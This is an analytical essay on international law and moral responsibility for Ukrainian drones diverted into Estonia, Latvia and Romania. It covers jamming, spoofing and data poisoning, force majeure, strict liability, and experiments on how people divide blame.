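Herem sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's assurance that it did not plan routes through Estonian airspace, and the wreckage found in Estonia contains no evidence against it. But the Swedish source accused Ukraine of flying near the border, not of planning to cross it. Some flying near the border is unavoidable because Ust-Luga lies close to Estonia, so Ukraine should be judged on whether its drones flew closer than they had to.

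For comparison, a different drone, a Russian one carrying explosives, hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați on 29 May and put two people in hospital. Russia denied responsibility, but Romania's foreign minister held it fully responsible without having to show that anyone in Russia had aimed at the building. Coca-Constantinescu (2026) argues in *Romania dispatch* that Russia's mass attacks near the border predictably send drones across it, and that this may be enough to make Russia answerable even without evidence of deliberate targeting.

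If that is a good argument against Russia over Galați, it also counts to some extent against Ukraine over Estonia and Latvia. Latvia's claim to have its oil tanks repaired doesn't depend on who started the war, though politicians are understandably more forgiving of a country resisting an invasion.

### What caused the diversions

Deliberate diversion could mean that Russia steers a drone to a particular place in Latvia, or that it pushes drones westwards without caring where they land. Sybiha's statement is consistent with either meaning.

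Most of the drones that entered Estonia stayed for only minutes, and many of those that fell in the Baltic states landed in fields or water. This looks more like drones losing their way than like Russia choosing targets. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes as "likely exaggerated" the claim that Russia systematically takes over Ukrainian drones and redirects them into NATO territory. It finds navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. But the pattern of flights and crashes is weaker evidence against the second kind of diversion, because a crash in an empty Lithuanian field can still alarm Lithuania.

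Herem said the possible causes included human or technical errors in setting the route, as well as electronic interference and physical damage from Russian air defences. He said nobody had a confirmed explanation for the drone that reached southern Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

The strike on the Latvian oil depot is harder to attribute to chance, because oil tanks cover a tiny part of the Latvian countryside and Ukraine had been sending drones to hit oil facilities in Russia. In their Just Security article, the international lawyers Schmitt and Klonowska suggest that jamming may have led onboard AI to mistake the Latvian terminal for a similar-looking one in Russia. If so, nobody intended to hit Latvia or directed the drone there.

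That would be very close to the first variant of the oil depot case. But Schmitt and Klonowska offer this explanation only as a possibility, and it requires the drone to have carried software that could recognise a target. Spoofing that sent the drone to the depot's coordinates would explain the strike equally well. An investigator could rule out the AI explanation if the drone's design records showed that it navigated by coordinates alone. The Constanța boat is less informative about autonomous weapons because, by Ukraine's account, it drifted after its operators lost control.

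### Russia's responsibility towards its neighbours

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out these two conditions in articles it completed in 2001. Lawyers regard most of the articles as stating rules that already bind all states, although the articles are not a treaty.

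Attribution is easy if Russian interference diverted the drones. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever a Russian jamming unit does counts as Russia's conduct. Schmitt and Klonowska add that this is true even if the jamming had effects that Russia did not intend, and even though the drones were Ukrainian.

Some of the obligations Russia may have breached require intent, but the duty to respect another state's sovereignty over its airspace does not. Schmitt and Klonowska therefore conclude that Russia violated the sovereignty of the Baltic states even if it diverted the drones by accident. It would not help Russia to show that nobody could have foreseen what the drone's AI would do, as long as the interference was a significant link in the causal chain.

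The UN Charter's ban on force is harder to apply. It forbids force "against" another state, and Schmitt and Klonowska take that word to imply a purpose. States have generally not treated a stray shell or malfunctioning missile as a use of force against the country where it lands. Russia can therefore argue that it used no force against Latvia if it was only defending its ports.

But Schmitt and Klonowska would treat this as conscious disregard, and hence as force "against" Russia's neighbours, if Russia knew or reasonably should have known that it was likely to send armed drones into them, and took no precautions and gave no warning. The test is sound where Russia knew, but "reasonably should have known" describes negligence rather than conscious disregard. If the ban requires a purpose, negligence shouldn't be enough to breach it.

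The law of neutrality protects the territory of states that stay out of a war. Spillover from fighting doesn't violate it if the spillover was unforeseeable. If it was foreseeable, lawyers weigh the fighting state's interest in operating effectively against the neutral state's interest in being left alone. Schmitt and Klonowska think the March crashes should have alerted Russia's operators to the danger, so Russia can't claim that the May incursions were unforeseeable. They call the balance close and say it would help to know whether Russia had other ways to defend its ports. They find for the neutral states because keeping them safe from physical harm is the central purpose of neutrality law.

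Schmitt and Klonowska hold that if Russia steered the drones into its neighbours to cause damage, and damage followed, an international armed conflict began between Russia and those states. An accident would not have that effect. This may be one reason for Baltic officials to be careful about alleging intent. The Lithuanian president's foreign policy adviser, for example, said only that deliberate redirection was possible.

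Russia has no good legal excuse. It can't plead self-defence, because Ukraine's attacks are lawful self-defence against an invasion. Necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation as the only way to save an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, but not if the state helped to create the danger, as Russia did. Force majeure excuses a state that could not have acted otherwise, but Russia can't rely on it because its own interference contributed to the incursions.

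### Ukraine as the launching state

Schmitt and Klonowska do not examine Ukraine's responsibility. Any conclusion about how the same rules apply to Ukraine is an inference from their analysis, and they might disagree with it.

Attributing the drone flights to Ukraine is as easy as attributing the interference to Russia, because Ukraine's forces launched the drones. Ukraine also seems to have breached its neighbours' sovereignty, at least in the simpler cases. Its armed drones entered Latvian airspace without permission, and launching them contributed as much to the incursion as Russia's interference did.

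Ukraine's best reply is that Russia brought the drones into Latvia. That would be persuasive if a Russian officer had taken control of a drone and flown it across the border. It is also fairly persuasive if Russia used a false position to guide the drone to the depot. But if Russia only jammed it, the drone crossed the border because Ukraine had sent it on a long flight near Latvia with navigation that could fail.

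If using force against a state requires intending to do so, Ukraine did not use force against Latvia, because it was aiming at Russia. Ukraine's legal position would be weaker if the Swedish source is right, because a state that uses a neighbour's border as a shield, knowing that drones often go astray there, might be consciously disregarding the danger to that neighbour. The neutrality argument against Ukraine would also be stronger, because a safer route would have been available.

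The Baltic states could make the flights lawful by consenting to them, but this would confirm Russia's accusation that they let Ukraine attack through their airspace. They therefore have good reason to insist that they never consented. They can do so without making a claim against Ukraine, since declining to pursue a claim does not mean admitting that Ukraine did nothing wrong.

Ukraine's right of self-defence doesn't clearly help either, because it justifies force against Russia, and Latvia has attacked nobody. Ukraine could plead necessity without facing the objection that defeats Russia's plea, since it did not create the danger it faces. But blowing up a Latvian oil tank does nothing to protect Ukraine, so Ukraine would have to argue that it needed to run the risk of a drone being diverted, and that no safer route or target would have served. It would also have to answer Schmitt and Klonowska's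 view that necessity is ruled out because sending armed drones into the Baltic states seriously impairs those states' own essential interests.

### Was force majeure still open after March?

Ukraine's remaining excuse is force majeure. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles, it would have to show that:

1. an irresistible force or an unforeseen event occurred;
2. this was beyond Ukraine's control;
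3. it made it materially impossible for Ukraine to meet its obligation;
4. the situation was not due to Ukraine's own conduct;
5. Ukraine had not assumed the risk.

On 23 March Ukraine could at least argue that the event was unforeseen, although both sides were using jamming and spoofing widely and a drone had strayed into Estonia the previous August. By 7 May that argument was no longer credible. If the March crashes should have alerted Russia's jamming operators, they should have alerted Ukraine even more, because Ukraine knew its own drones and their routes.

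Ukraine could still rely on the other half of the first condition, because a danger can be irresistible even if it was foreseen. Once a drone loses its signal and can no longer receive orders, nobody in Ukraine can turn it round.

The outcome therefore depends on whether impossibility is judged when the drone crosses the border or before it is launched. Ukraine can't stop the drone as it crosses the border. Before launch, Ukraine can choose another route, wait for a day with less interference, or set the drone to crash soon after it loses its position, though an early crash could endanger a Russian town below. These precautions may be difficult, but the rule excuses Ukraine only if meeting its obligation is impossible.

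The time of launch seems the better choice. Otherwise a state could plead force majeure for any badly aimed shell once it had left the gun. A 1906 incident supports this view. French officers at firing practice on a warship killed an American on another vessel. They had not meant to hit him, and nobody could have stopped the shot once it was fired, but France had to pay because its officers had been careless.

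The fourth condition needs a similar reading. Schmitt and Klonowska deny Russia the excuse because its actions contributed to the incursions. If any contribution were enough to rule out the excuse, Ukraine would lose it too, since it launched the drones. So would nearly any other state, because a state rarely breaks an obligation without having helped to bring the situation about. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, notes that a state that merely contributed in good faith may still have the excuse, but a negligent state does not.

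After March, Ukraine could probably use the excuse only for an incident that careful planning would not have prevented. An incident caused by a new method of Russian interference might qualify if no reasonable test would have revealed the drone's weakness to it, but the loss of a third or fourth drone in the same way on the same route would not.

Ukraine might have a better case over Constanța. The Baltic crashes gave it less warning of this risk, because they involved a different kind of weapon in a different place from a naval drone in the Black Sea. Ukraine also says it told Romania about the danger, but it matters when it did so. Ukraine lost control of the boats on 4 June, and Romania's defence ministry learned of the object in the port only about four hours before it exploded the next morning. If Ukraine knew overnight that an armed boat was drifting towards Romania and said nothing,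 jamming would not excuse its failure to warn Romania.

### Should force majeure ever excuse an autonomous weapon?

Albader would deny the defence to any state whose autonomous weapon breaks the laws of war by mistake, including when an enemy has hijacked the weapon. Albader accepts that no autonomous weapon can be completely secure, and that a state may find it impossible to regain control of a hijacked one. But in Albader's view, the state assumed the risk by deploying the weapon despite knowing the danger, so it always fails the fifth condition.

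The main reason for the proposal is that if hacking counted as an irresistible force, states could avoid responsibility whenever somebody hacked one of their weapons. Albader also points to the treaty on damage by space objects, under which a state that launches a satellite must pay for any harm the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch was.

But the example of satellites better supports the opposite conclusion. States accepted absolute liability for space objects by signing a treaty that says so, and they have signed no such treaty for autonomous weapons. A state can also assume a risk "by clear implication", and Albader has to rely on this. But a state's knowledge that something may go wrong is weak evidence that it has agreed to be liable whatever the cause. Albader even argues that a state assumes the risk when it deploys a weapon after taking every precaution, which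 would make a careful state no less liable than a careless one.

The argument would also apply to weapons that are not autonomous. Air forces know that any bomber may get into trouble, yet Albader accepts that force majeure may excuse a state when an aircraft in distress accidentally releases its bombs, if nobody could have avoided the distress. It is hard to see why a drone that an enemy has overpowered should be treated differently merely because it selects its own targets.

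An enemy's involvement does not by itself rule out a defence of force majeure. Greece requisitioned French lighthouses in 1915, and enemy action later destroyed them. When France sought restitution, an arbitral tribunal rejected the claim on the basis of force majeure. Albader cites the case as evidence that the defence can apply in war. The case differs from that of a diverted drone, though, because Greece was only looking after the lighthouses, whereas a state launches its drone at a target.

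Albader is probably right about most real cases, because jamming and spoofing are so common that a state that ignores them should not meet the ordinary conditions for force majeure. That is a reason to apply those conditions strictly, but it doesn't require a rule that the defence always fails.

### Honest mistakes and faulty designs

Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that existing autonomous weapons create no new gap in the responsibility of states. A commander has to authorise the weapon's use in accordance with the laws of war. If the authorisation breaches those laws, the state is responsible because the commander is one of its organs. Nobody has to prove that the commander was blameworthy or that a particular physical act caused the harm.

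Schmitt and Klonowska, by contrast, look for a causal chain from Russia's interference to the Baltic states because they have a different obligation in mind. A commander who orders an attack without checking the target breaches a duty at that moment, whatever happens next, but a state violates a neighbour's airspace only if something enters it. Anyone alleging that violation therefore has to connect the state's conduct to the entry.

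Pacholska tests her view on an invented case in which an automatic weapon guards a military base near a front line. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base after dark, and the weapon's sensors identify them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check. The sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other version, the weapon fires without a separate check.

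In the second version, the state is responsible because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The first version is more controversial. If no other precaution was feasible, the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that such a mistake breaks no rule, because the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters forbids only intentional attacks on civilians. A claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia took this view in 2005, and so did the English High Court in 2017. Other scholars hold that the duty concerns what the attacker hits, so a mistake is still a breach.

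The same reasoning applies to a deceived commander. Suppose State B spoofs A's drone onto the grain store, and no feasible check would have revealed the spoofing. On Pacholska's view, A has broken no rule of war and therefore owes the workers' families nothing under the law of state responsibility. If A skipped a feasible check, it owes them reparation.

Latvia can claim against whichever state violated its airspace without showing intent, whereas civilians in a country at war may have no claim if the attacker was honestly and reasonably mistaken. The law could therefore protect empty oil tanks in a neutral country better than people at work in an enemy one. This is odd but makes some sense, because states at war are allowed to attack each other but not Latvia.

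Pacholska also distinguishes a simple mechanical malfunction, which usually counts as force majeure, from an overlooked design fault, which can make the state responsible because it should have found the fault when it reviewed the weapon. Albader holds the state responsible for malfunctions too. A broken wire is a malfunction, but a receiver that accepts a false satellite signal is working as its engineers built it, so the problem is closer to a design fault, at least if spoofing was already common when the state approved the weapon. The same seems true of a model that confuses two oil terminals.

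Pacholska suggests treating a future weapon that could rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, but only when deciding whether the state is responsible. The state could then be held to account without charging a commander who had followed every procedure. She does not discuss what would happen if an enemy seized such a weapon, but by the logic of agency it would presumably act for whichever state was directing it.

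### Paying without proof of fault

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes a similar idea for war. A state would pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody had been careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it commonly applies to useful activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, such as keeping a wild animal.

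Crootof argues that victims would find it almost impossible to prove carelessness, because so many people design, build and use an autonomous weapon and its behaviour is so hard to predict. Strict liability would also affect how often states use such weapons, not just how carefully. Suppose a drone launched with every reasonable precaution still has a 1% chance of going astray and doing $1 million of damage. If the state pays only for carelessness, it pays nothing and has no financial reason to launch fewer drones. Under strict liability, each launch adds an average of $10,000 to its costs, so it should cancel raids that are not worth the extra money.

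The risk of hacking and spoofing is one argument for the proposal. Crootof expects that a state that had to pay when an enemy diverted its weapons would secure them better or use them less.

She also thinks states may be more willing to pay than to accept blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system had labelled the plane a fighter, and the crew had authorised the system to fire. The United States offered compensation soon afterwards and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. A scheme that clearly separated payment from guilt might make such settlements easier.

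This is difficult to combine with Pacholska's view. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, then a state whose careful commander was deceived has committed no war tort, and strict liability does not apply. To help the families at the grain store, the scheme would have to define the violation by what the weapon hit, whatever the commander knew or intended.

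Russia could also exploit strict liability by diverting more drones, because Ukraine would have to pay for every one that went astray. Crootof would let a state defend itself by showing that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk, but Latvia took no such risk. Ukraine would need a right to recover the money from Russia, much as a European manufacturer may be able to recover compensation from a hacker. That right would be of little use unless a court could enforce it, and Crootof lists Russia among the powers that do not accept the general authority of the International Court of Justice.

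This objection is serious, but it mostly concerns who should ultimately pay. Latvia is more likely to get money from Ukraine than from Russia, and people whose property has burned don't want to wait for Ukraine and Russia to settle who owes what. States already make voluntary payments of this kind. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and to the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Ukraine could pay for the Latvian tanks in the same way without waiting for a treaty or withdrawing its accusation against Russia.

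## How blame divides, and whether anyone is left to answer

If Ukraine pays for the oil tanks in Latvia, Latvia can claim less from Russia, because the repair cost is limited. Blaming Russia more doesn't have to mean blaming Ukraine less, though people often talk as if it did.

### Is blame a fixed sum?

The harm can be mostly B's fault without A's fault being small. Suppose we score blame out of ten, and A's commander gets 4 for launching the drone without an hour-long check. If the drone then hits the grain store because of an ordinary malfunction, the commander might bear all the blame. If B's officer deliberately steers it there and gets 9, the commander's share falls to 4 out of 13, or about 31%. The commander's score is still 4, because the commander skipped the same check and knew the same things in both cases.

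The commander still has a good excuse if B used a trick that no reasonable army would have expected. But that excuse is ignorance, and it would work just as well if a freak fault had caused the strike.

Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, defends a rival view as an account of the legal doctrine. On this view, the search for who is responsible works backwards from the injury and stops when it reaches causes "sufficient to absorb responsibility", because none remains to trace to anyone further back. In a takeover, the search soon reaches B's officer, who chose the store and flew the drone there, so A is not held responsible. In a case of jamming, the search would probably continue back to A's launch, because the drone's model can't bear responsibility and operators who were protecting their depot may bear little.

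Those results are sensible, but data poisoning is a problem for this view. Tracing responsibility back from the deaths, we reach A's careless testers before B, who planted the false labels months earlier. If the testers absorb the responsibility, B bears none. Abrams could reply that carelessness absorbs little. But then responsibility depends on how badly each person behaved as well as on who was nearest, and it is hard to see why a serious wrong close to the deaths should erase responsibility for a lesser one further back.

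Compensation has to be divided between the states at fault, so whatever B pays reduces what A owes. If the workers' families have lost $3 million, they shouldn't collect $6 million because two states were at fault. A could pay the whole sum and recover part of it from B, as a manufacturer may from a hacker. Prison sentences aren't divided this way, so when two people are guilty of the same killing, convicting one doesn't shorten the other's sentence.

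### How people assign blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people treat blame as something to divide up. According to *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), Fincham and Shultz found in 1981 that people put less blame on a more distant contributor to a harm if another person then voluntarily did something immoral that directly caused it. That finding would favor A's commander if an enemy took over A's weapon.

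Phillips and Shaw asked whether people blame the last person to act less if someone else planned the act. In data poisoning, too, B acts first and A's commander last. In their first study, 78 American adults read about a government that causes a food shortage, after which hungry industrial workers raid a village and kill people. In one version the government causes the shortage on purpose to provoke the raid, and in the other by accident. The workers don't know the government's aims in either version. When the government provoked the raid on purpose, the workers' average blame rating fell from 5.32 to 4.35 and the government's rose from 5.05 to 6.27, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

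In the second study, of 334 people, the workers got less blame in one condition without the government getting more, so blame did not behave like the fixed sum that the result above suggests. The government always planned a raid on one particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the planned village (3.89 against 4.27), while the government's rating barely changed (6.05 against 6.01). The difference in the workers' ratings was only just statistically significant.

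Phillips and Shaw then tested the fixed-sum idea directly, under the name "conservation of moral responsibility". They used four stories, with 189 people and then with 405. People who thought the manipulator had *made* the other person act tended to blame the manipulated person less. Their opinion of how wrongly the manipulator had behaved did not explain the drop. This is decent evidence against a fixed sum, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers measured these opinions instead of varying them, so they can't be sure which led to which. In a last study, with 300 people, participants didn't think the circumstances had more influence when somebody had created them on purpose.

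Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, investigated which aspects of manipulation affect how people assign responsibility. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill another man. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7, on a score combining moral responsibility, blame, free will and causation. Across the six stories, characters manipulated by another person averaged 3.52, against 5.74 for characters who had reacted to an animal or a thing.

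The later experiments changed one feature at a time. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human being, whether that person acted deliberately, or whether they foresaw how the second person would react. These features did make a difference:

| What the first person did | Second person's rating without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action | 4.93 | 4.53 |
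| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also changed the second person's desires directly, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

(The last two rows cover only stories in which the second person meant to kill.) Murray and Lombrozo call direct interference with someone's thinking "bypassing", and it had by far the largest effect. B's false labels are more like a change to someone's surroundings, because they give A a false picture of the world but leave the commander free to reason about it. If the ratings carried over to war, B's plot would reduce the commander's blame only modestly. The commander also has a better excuse than the businessman, because the commander never meant to kill anyone at the grain store.

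Murray and Lombrozo also found some effect in the other direction, with the second person's intent lowering the first person's rating. When the tourist, or the equivalent person in another story, had only foreseen the second person's reaction, the first person's average rating was 4.45 if the second person merely foresaw the death and 3.86 if the second person intended it. A deployer who expects interference is in a roughly similar position, so an enemy's malice might lower A's rating by about 0.6 of a point. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that a person who intends a result will find another way to reach it if the first is blocked, so the result depends more on that person and less on everyone else. That is plausible as an account of causes, since an officer who had taken over the drone and missed the grain store might well have tried again, but it doesn't follow that A was any less careless.

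Other evidence is mixed. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* compared a person who instigates a harm with one who carries it out. Participants put more blame on the one who carried it out, and were more lenient toward an instigator who hadn't intended the death. There was no evidence that the other person's intentions mattered, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

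None of these researchers asked about anyone quite like A's commander. In some of Murray and Lombrozo's stories, a person manipulates an animal or a robot. The manipulator's average rating was 6.59, and the animal or robot's was 2.06, which suggests that people would blame B heavily for a spoofed drone. But nobody rated whoever had sent out the animal or robot, so the results don't show how much blame would be left for A.

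Asking who caused the harm doesn't provide an independent check either. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers 2018) describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant is allowed to. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the statement that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 and the same statement about the assistant at −1.2. The two did the same thing, so the ratings must partly reflect who had broken a rule. Someone who says that B "caused" the deaths may likewise be saying that B behaved worse.

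Summers also reports that people give more causal weight to a person who feeds a dying fire than to a wind that does the same. They would probably treat a jammer and a thunderstorm differently too, even if both knocked out the drone's receiver at the same spot. Summers thinks results like these could help lawyers understand court decisions, since judges often say they decide questions of cause by common sense.

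People may be wrong to go easier on someone whom an enemy has manipulated. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys philosophers who think that being subject to another person's will significantly affects our freedom and responsibility, and it sets out challenges to their view. The commander's case also gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose B's agents supplied the false labels in one war and a tired contractor supplied them in another. The commander sees the same test results and makes the same decision in both. If trusting those results was careless in the second war, it is hard to see why B's involvement would make it less careless in the first. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how the public will react than to what the commander deserves.

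### Control and care

If blame isn't a fixed sum, we need two scales to describe it instead of a single one from "all A's fault" to "all B's fault". One measures how much control B had over the strike, and the other measures how careful A was. The table places the five variants of the oil depot case on both scales. We assume that when B jams, it does so carefully and only to protect its depot, but that in the other variants B knows it is putting people at risk.

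| Interference, from least enemy control to most | Who is to blame if A was careful | Who is to blame if A was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Possibly nobody | A, for example for letting a lost drone go on hunting by camera |
| Data poisoning | B, for endangering people near any silo | B, and those on A's side who never checked the labels |
| Adversarial input | B, for drawing the strike to an occupied building | B, and A for using a model it had not tested against such patterns |
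| Spoofing | B, for choosing the store | B, and A for trusting a satellite position it could have checked |
| Takeover | B | B, and A for leaving the control link insecure |

In all five rows, A's carelessness adds someone to the list of those to blame and removes nobody. A is to blame for different things in different rows, from the deaths themselves after jamming to making someone else's crime too easy after a takeover.

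More control doesn't automatically mean more blame for B, which does nothing wrong if it spoofs the drone into an empty lake.

An army may also guard against some kinds of interference more carefully than others. It might have spent heavily on resisting jamming but never asked where its training pictures came from. Its general reputation for care is therefore weak evidence of who was at fault for a particular strike.

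### What each way of assigning blame encourages

Suppose A can harden its drone against interference by its enemy, B. Hardening adds $5,000 to the cost of each launch and cuts the chance of diversion from 2% to 0.5%, and a diverted drone does $1 million of harm. Hardening then prevents an average of $15,000 of harm per launch, three times what it costs. But if B alone takes the blame and pays whenever it has interfered, A's only gains from hardening are a clear conscience and a few more drones that reach their targets. A also has a reason to keep poor records, because it can then allege interference after any accident.

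If A alone takes the blame and pays, as under Crootof's strict liability, it will make its drones harder to deceive or redirect. But B can still divert them without penalty, and may even gain from the deaths.

Splitting the bill equally can still leave A with too little incentive to harden the weapon. A now saves $7,500 per launch by hardening, so it still pays the $5,000. If hardening cost $10,000, it would still prevent more harm than it cost, but A would save money by leaving it out. A larger share for A would solve this, but because the total bill is fixed, strengthening one side's incentive weakens the other's.

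Blame and punishment don't have this problem because they have no fixed total. A court can convict B's officer for choosing the store, and A can dismiss the commander who skipped the check, without either penalty reducing the other. B's operators should not be punished for careful jamming. Otherwise they would have to lose the depot or face trial for defending it.

These incentives are weaker in war than in business because neither side is likely to submit to a court while the fighting lasts. But each may depend on allies, arms suppliers and voters who care about how civilians die and can hold both states to account at once.

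### Proving what happened

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) imagines a pilot who attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed it as a military target. Investigators later discover that the vehicles carried refugees and that the drones had misinterpreted the data. That finding would be just as accurate if an enemy had caused the error, so investigators could mistake a deceived weapon for a faulty one.

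Investigators can start with how often each cause occurs. If 2% of A's drones stray because of interference and 0.5% because of their own faults, the odds are 4 to 1 that B was responsible for a drone that strayed. That is far too weak to convict anyone, and the straying itself can't improve the odds because it fits both explanations equally well. Investigators need evidence that fits one explanation much better than the other. For example, three other drones nearby might have lost their satellite signals in the same minute. If that is 90% likely under jamming and 1% likely when a single receiver fails, the odds rise to 360 to 1.

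Even then, investigators know only why the drone was over the grain store, and they still have to find out why it attacked. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) separates the question of whether an AI system caused an incident from the question of why it did. The paper also examines the evidence investigators might have, including the training data, records of what the system did, the system itself or a similar one, and its source code.

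If A has the drone's last picture and the exact model, its engineers can test whether the panels caused the mistake by editing them out of the picture and running the model again. If "fuel tank" changes to "silo", the panels made the difference. The engineers need the exact model because a rebuilt one might not make the same mistake. Schneider and Breitinger explain that an identical copy is hard to rebuild because training starts from random numbers, uses the data in a random order and runs on hardware that doesn't always give the same result twice. If the drone was still learning in flight, the only exact copy may have burned with it.

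People can also destroy or fake the evidence. In one of Schneider and Breitinger's examples, someone buys a delivery drone, changes its objective so that it drops an object on a person, then resets it to its harmless settings. In war, A could similarly replace a bad model with a good one and claim that only enemy interference could explain the strike. B could take down the remains of the panels and say that A had bombed civilians on purpose.

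Each side tends to hold the evidence against itself. A has the model, the training data and the test reports, which would reveal any carelessness. B has its transmitter records and, if the strike was on its territory, the ruins and the wreckage. A could make its records more credible by giving a neutral body a cryptographic hash of each file as soon as the file exists. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But an unaltered record can still be wrong, as when a spoofed drone logs a false position.

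In a criminal trial, such doubt can protect both sides. If A's commander says that B may have caused the strike, B's officer says that A's drone may have been faulty, and the court can't rule out either account, it has to acquit both, even though someone may be guilty. Unlike a true responsibility gap, this is a failure of proof, and better records can reduce it. Lowering the standard of proof would risk imprisoning the wrong person. An inquiry into the two states could more fairly draw conclusions against whichever one destroys or withholds its records, because a mistaken conclusion about a state wouldn't send anyone to prison.

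Investigators who can't establish what the enemy did may blame whoever is easiest to find. Devitt (2022) warns that operators can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a failure in a much larger system, and expects society to punish them after incidents while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little accountability. An enemy that hides its interference well makes this more likely, because the launch order may be the only human decision anyone can document.

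### Whether it matters which side fights justly

The five variants leave out who started the war. Devitt, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, holds that nations are responsible for the decision to go to war, and soldiers for their conduct within it. On this view, A's commander owes the workers at the grain store the same care whether A is invading B or repelling an invasion. That seems right about precautions, because the workers are in the same danger either way and an untested model is no safer when used for a good cause.

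Other philosophers hold that soldiers on an unjust side may not attack even military targets. If they are right and A is the aggressor, A's commander was wrong to launch at the depot, however thoroughly the weapon was tested. If B is the aggressor, its operators are protecting fuel for a war that B ought to stop, so they have a somewhat weaker claim to self-defence. But B's aggression wouldn't excuse A for skipping a check.

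The justice of the war therefore matters most when everyone has followed the rules of fighting. Leaders who start an unjust war can foresee that weapons will go astray in it, and they are to blame for the resulting deaths even if every officer on both sides was careful. But this blame is very general. It covers the workers at the grain store along with everyone else who dies in the war, and it leaves their families without an explanation of why this drone hit this building. Both governments will also usually claim to be defending themselves.

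### When nobody did wrong

It is tempting to think that enemy interference at least removes the worry about responsibility gaps, because there is always a human being behind it:

1. Whenever an enemy interferes with a weapon, some person decides to interfere.
2. If the interference leads to civilian deaths, that person helped to cause them.
3. So somebody is always to blame for the deaths.

The premises are true, or nearly so, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can help cause harm without being to blame for it. People who jam a drone to save their depot may have done nothing wrong.

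In the hard case for the argument, B's operators see a drone heading for the depot and jam it over the emptiest land they can. A had tested the drone under jamming and set it to attack only near the depot, and to abort if it could no longer estimate its position well enough. The drone drifts, but its estimate still puts it inside the permitted area. Its camera picks up the grain store at dusk, its model makes a mistake that no reasonable test would have uncovered, and the workers die. The final error was the machine's, and nobody intended the deaths or neglected any duty to prevent them.

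Sometimes even a thorough inquiry will find nobody who should have done more. The objection that somebody must have been careless is still usually worth raising, because Crawford, as Devitt reports, thinks people wrongly attribute systemic collateral damage to accident, and a single strike may not reveal whether the harm was systemic or accidental. But investigators who refuse to accept that there may be nobody at fault will end up inventing a duty after the event in order to say that someone broke it.

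Blaming the aggressor's leaders may ensure that someone answers for the harm when one side's war is clearly unjust. This approach fails if both governments had reasonable grounds to think they were defending themselves, and it never identifies a fault in how the weapon was used.

A better reply starts from the decision to use such drones. Suppose A's engineers estimate that, even with every reasonable precaution, one launch in 10,000 will end in a blameless mistake of this kind. If A plans 2,000 launches, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. Whoever approved the plan accepted that chance on behalf of people who had no say in it. If the plan was justified, it would be unfair to blame them for approving it. But it is fair to ask A to explain why the risk was worth taking, find out what went wrong, and pay the families. B can explain why it jammed the drone where it did. In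 that sense there are people left to answer for the deaths, although none of them deserves punishment.

Sparrow might say that this isn't enough, since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. If he means someone to blame, the requirement is too strict. An artillery crew can kill civilians because of a fault in a shell that no inspection would have found, and few people conclude that artillery is therefore forbidden. If he means someone who must explain the deaths and make amends, A meets the requirement if it does both.

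Sparrow's worry has more force when A launches many drones. Drones are cheap and spare A's own soldiers, so A may send far more of them than it would ever have sent pilots. At 50,000 launches, the same error rate would produce about five blameless strikes on civilians, each with the same good excuse. A would then have to defend the number of launches as well as the care it took over each one.
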